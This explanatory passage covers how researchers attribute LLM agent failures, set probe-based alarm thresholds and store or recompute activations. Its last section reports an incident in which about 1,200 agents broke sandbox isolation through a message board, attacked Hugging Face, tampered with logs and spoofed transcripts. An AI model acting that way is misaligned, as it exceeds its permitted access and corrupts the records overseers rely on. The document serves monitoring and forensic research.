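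She can use the same formula for an intervention on activations. For example, she might steer call 2 towards treating the first file as outdated and count how often the script changes. If the script never changes, the intervention can't affect any later call, because call 2 passes on only the script.

The formula fails if A can affect C without going through B. In an ordinary conversation, call 3 would receive the file names as well as the total, so the model might detect the duplicate in that call. The researcher would then have to replay the run from call 2 onwards.

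### Several levels of explanation

Tools for reading activations have worked mostly on tasks that fit in one pass. In the 2026 position paper *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. A surface-level failure is a mistake in the output, such as a missing bracket in a command. In a trajectory-level failure, the agent makes a wrong decision, though its outputs can be well formed. In one of their examples, the agent is asked to find Cristiano Ronaldo's World Cup statistics on ESPN's website but ends up on Wikipedia.

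They list three assumptions that hold for simple tasks but often not for agents:

- Localizability: a few components and positions within one step account for the behaviour.
- Stationarity: the researcher can compare two runs whose contexts are nearly identical.
- A closed system: the outcome depends only on what happens inside the model.

The wrong payment violates the last assumption, because the activations in call 5 would be the same if €18,400 had been the correct total. According to the position paper, an agent can also make a wrong decision and then carry out several steps properly before anything visibly fails. A researcher who reads activations from the call where the failure appears may therefore be examining the wrong call.

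In their study of the web agent, Aghzal and colleagues credit a remedy to a separate preprint, *Understanding LLM Agents Requires a Chain of Attribution*. It argues that explaining agents takes several levels of attribution, which combine analysis of behaviour and of the model's internals. The position paper recommends a compatible procedure, in which researchers use correlations and behaviour to find candidate causes, then test them by intervention. One could attribute the wrong payment to the script, then the script to call 2, and only then look for the layers and positions that mattered in that call. *Position*, a paper on the accountable deployment of agents, similarly proposes monitoring them with light checks all the time and deeper analysis only when those checks detect an incident.

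Aghzal and colleagues argue that analysing behaviour isn't enough, because it shows when agents fail but not what in their internal computation causes the failure, and because tests may miss rare failures. This is only partly convincing for the payment, since a developer who knows that the script counts every file can fix it. The argument is more convincing if the same misunderstanding could produce a different error next month. But Aghzal and colleagues also note that no benchmark for agents includes known internal causes, so researchers can't yet check whether an explanation based on internal computation is correct.

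### Feature scores and execution traces

Chaduvula and colleagues compared explanations of single predictions with explanations of runs. In the single-prediction task, a model decided whether a job advertisement was for an IT job. An explanation ranked the words by their influence, and the researchers tested how stable the ranking was under small changes to the data. The rank correlation was 0.86 for a simple classifier based on word counts and 0.61 for a small neural network.

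An agent's run has no comparable fixed list of inputs, so the researchers created one. For 50 airline customer-service runs, a judge model checked each run against six requirements, such as consistent state tracking and correct tool use. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict success from the six labels and used Shapley values to measure each label's influence. Following the user's intent, tracking state and using tools correctly had much more influence than the other three.

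This ranking can mislead about causes. Runs with tool errors succeeded more often than runs without them (70% against 57%), possibly because those agents were attempting more complex actions. The link between state tracking and failure also rests on a small sample, 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, but another table in the paper counts 22 failures and 28 successes.

Chaduvula and colleagues propose that an explanation of a run should come with its evidence and a check that others can repeat. For the payment, the explanation is that the script counted invoice 107 twice. The evidence is the script and the list of files, and the check is the rerun that prints €15,200.

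### Resampling the reasoning

A single call can also contain a long chain of steps if the model reasons in writing. Bogdan and others (2025) and Macar and others (2026) study such reasoning by resampling it. The researcher cuts the text just before a sentence s, has the model continue many times, and compares the results with continuations that keep s:

effect of s = P(result | text including s) − P(result | same text with a different sentence in place of s)

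Suppose that in call 2 the model wrote, "There are 12 files, so I'll add up all of them." The researcher generates 100 continuations from just after this sentence and 100 from just before it, then removes any from the second group that begin by saying the same thing. If 90% of the scripts in the first group count both versions of the invoice and 60% in the second group do, the sentence raises the share of scripts that count both by 30 percentage points.

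Resampling the sentence replaces it with text from the model's own distribution, whereas deleting it, though simpler, could leave a gap that the model would never have produced. But the model may still return to the same idea two sentences later, which would make the original sentence seem unimportant. To measure the importance of the idea rather than the sentence, the researcher has to keep only the continuations in which the idea never reappears.

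A single call with 50 sentences requires 5,000 continuations if each sentence gets 100. AttriCoT, which Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues describe in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, needs less computation. It builds a structural causal model of the reasoning and estimates each part's importance from the log-probability of later text. The number of forward passes grows in proportion to the number of parts.

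Other researchers apply similar ideas to whole runs. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) divides a run into its observations and actions and looks for the ones that led to a given action. *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) uses a structural causal model and counterfactual changes to test whether an agent's written reasoning produces its answer or only justifies it afterwards.

None of this requires access to activations, but once resampling has found a sentence that matters, patching the activations over that sentence could show which later tokens depend on it.

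### From scores to alarms

A probe that reads every call gives a score for each step, but someone has to decide whether to stop the run. If the probe raises a false alarm on a share p of harmless steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each call has a 5% chance of raising an alarm and the calls are independent, the chance of at least one alarm is 22.6% in a run of five calls, 40.1% in ten and 64.2% in twenty. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses this calculation to argue that researchers should evaluate alarms on whole tasks. If the calls are not independent, the figure for ten calls can be anywhere from 5% to 50%.

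To set a threshold for whole tasks, one can run the agent on m harmless tasks, record the highest score in each, and use the largest of these as the threshold. The chance that more than a share α of new harmless tasks will exceed it is at most (1 − α)ᵐ. For 95% confidence that false alarms will affect no more than 5% of harmless tasks, m must be at least 59, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The tasks must be independent, so 59 steps from the same few runs would not be enough.

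Gao tested probes on four prediction problems and set the thresholds before looking at the test results:

| What the monitor predicts | AUC | Detected with a 5% limit on false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the stakes of an input are high | 0.957 | 64.2% |
| Whether the model will refuse a request | 0.935 | 71.9% |
| Whether an agent will carry out an injected instruction | 0.922 | 0 of 38 cases |
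| Whether a web agent will fail its task | 0.874 | No threshold possible, with only 23 harmless task types |

The monitors in the first two rows combine activations with the text, and those in the last two use activations alone. An AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that would raise too many alarms to be usable. In the third row, the scores ranked individual attempts well, but no unsafe attempt scored above the strict threshold.

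Activations improved detection in the first two problems. Text-only monitors detected 37.8% of high-stakes inputs and 61.3% of refusals at the same false-alarm limit. For injected instructions, a text monitor and a last-token probe each detected 2 of the 38 cases. When Gao relaxed the limit to 10%, the last-token probe raised false alarms in 18.7% of cases, because the test tasks differed from those used to set the threshold.

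A high AUC clearly doesn't show that activation alarms work, but we can't conclude from the zero in the table that they fail in general. The agent experiments used only one model, with 7 billion parameters, and the experiment on injected instructions grouped ten attempts at the same task into each case, which is a harsher test than a single run.

### The cost of keeping activations

To read activations after an incident, a researcher needs either a recording or a way to compute them again. In a model with 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, at 2 bytes per number, one residual-stream vector per layer takes up

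80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes

per token. That is about 1.3 MB per token, or 1.3 TB per million tokens. Text needs roughly 4 bytes per token, so the recording is more than 300,000 times as large.

Agents process the same text repeatedly. If each of 100 calls adds 2,000 tokens to a conversation, recording the activations for every full context means storing 10.1 million token positions, or about 13 TB. But the activations for an unchanged beginning stay the same, so only the 200,000 new positions need to be stored, which takes 262 GB. Keeping one layer instead of 80 reduces this to about 3.3 GB.

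Speed is less of an obstacle. On a model with 7 billion parameters, Gao found that capturing one layer's activations caused no measurable delay for single requests and slowed batches of eight by 0.067%. The difficulty for a developer is choosing which layers and positions to capture before anyone knows what will go wrong.

The alternative is to save the tokens and the weights and recompute the activations when needed. This is faster than the original run because the tokens are already known, so the network can process a whole context in one pass. A pass takes roughly two operations per parameter per token. For a model with 70 billion parameters and a million tokens, that is 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, which take a little over two minutes on hardware that sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second. Attention over long contexts adds more operations.

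The recomputed values rarely match the originals exactly. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can affect its result. With three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000 both times. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Servers divide their sums differently depending on the hardware and on how many requests they process together. The differences are usually tiny, but in models that send each token to only a few of many subnetworks, a tiny difference can send a token to another subnetwork and change its activations considerably.

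Incomplete records cause larger errors. The same text can correspond to different tokens, so a developer should save the token IDs. The saved context may also lack an image, a hidden instruction or reasoning that the scaffold deleted. If the server deleted parts of the cache during the run, as MEMENTO does, the researcher also needs a record of those deletions.

A developer can make these errors easier to detect by saving the log-probability of each generated token, which takes only a few bytes. The researcher then recomputes the log-probabilities and compares them with the saved ones. Small differences probably come from rounding, while large ones suggest that she has the wrong weights or the wrong text.

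### An investigation of 1,200 agents

In a multi-agent system, the messages between agents are also arrows in the graph. The sender's activations could show what it represented when it wrote a message, and the reader's how it interpreted that message. Work in this direction includes AcMAS, which Gao cites as using activations to deal with attacks in multi-agent systems.

A real case shows how much else an investigation needs. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent a total of six days at OpenAI. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned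 message board. According to *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a blog post by the company noze, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 agents took part in the attack.

The sandboxes were supposed to isolate these agents, so the graph should have had no arrows between them. The board made about 1.4 million arrows possible, one from each agent to each of the others. But a message affects an agent only if it enters that agent's context, so an investigator needs to know which agents read each message as well as which agent wrote it.

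The investigators examined transcripts of the agents' runs. Transcripts and messages are enough to count the participants, date the first messages and follow the agents' stated reasons. The findings described here don't establish whether the investigators also had activations, but none of these findings requires them. Each kind of record could answer different questions:

| Record | What it could show | What it would leave open |
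|---|---|---|
| Messages on the board | What the agents told one another, and when | Which agents acted on a message |
| Transcripts | What an agent had read and written before it acted | Whether its stated reason was the real one |
| Tool and network logs | What the agents did | Why they did it |
| Activations | Whether an agent represented its actions as forbidden or as part of a test | How an idea reached it from another agent |
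| Replays from saved states | Whether an agent would have joined in without a certain message | Which part of its training made it likely to join |

Activations could add most to the finding about motive. According to noze's summary, the agents wanted to understand how the scorer of their test worked. An agent's written reasoning can support this, but may not be what drove its actions. An investigator could remove messages about the scorer, replay the decision and see whether the agent still takes part. She could also read the activations at that point to check whether the agent represented the scorer or something it had not mentioned.

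If each agent had processed a million tokens with the 80-layer model above, storing all the activations would have taken about 1.6 petabytes, compared with about 5 gigabytes for the text. It would make more sense to use the messages and logs to choose a few hundred calls and recompute the activations for only those.

METR wants future investigations to establish how an agent's reasoning developed, whether it deceived people, and whether it would have behaved even worse under other circumstances, according to the news site The Decoder. Replays could test the last of these. METR also wants to know whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. Because the weights were already fixed when the incident began, that answer would have to come from training records and experiments rather than from the graph of the incident.

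The incident also shows why an investigator has to verify the records before recomputing activations from them. Greenblatt reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs, and according to noze's post, 7% of the examined transcripts were spoofed. Activations recomputed from a false transcript show how the model would process text it never received. Saved log-probabilities could help detect spoofing if the server stores them where the agents can't change them.
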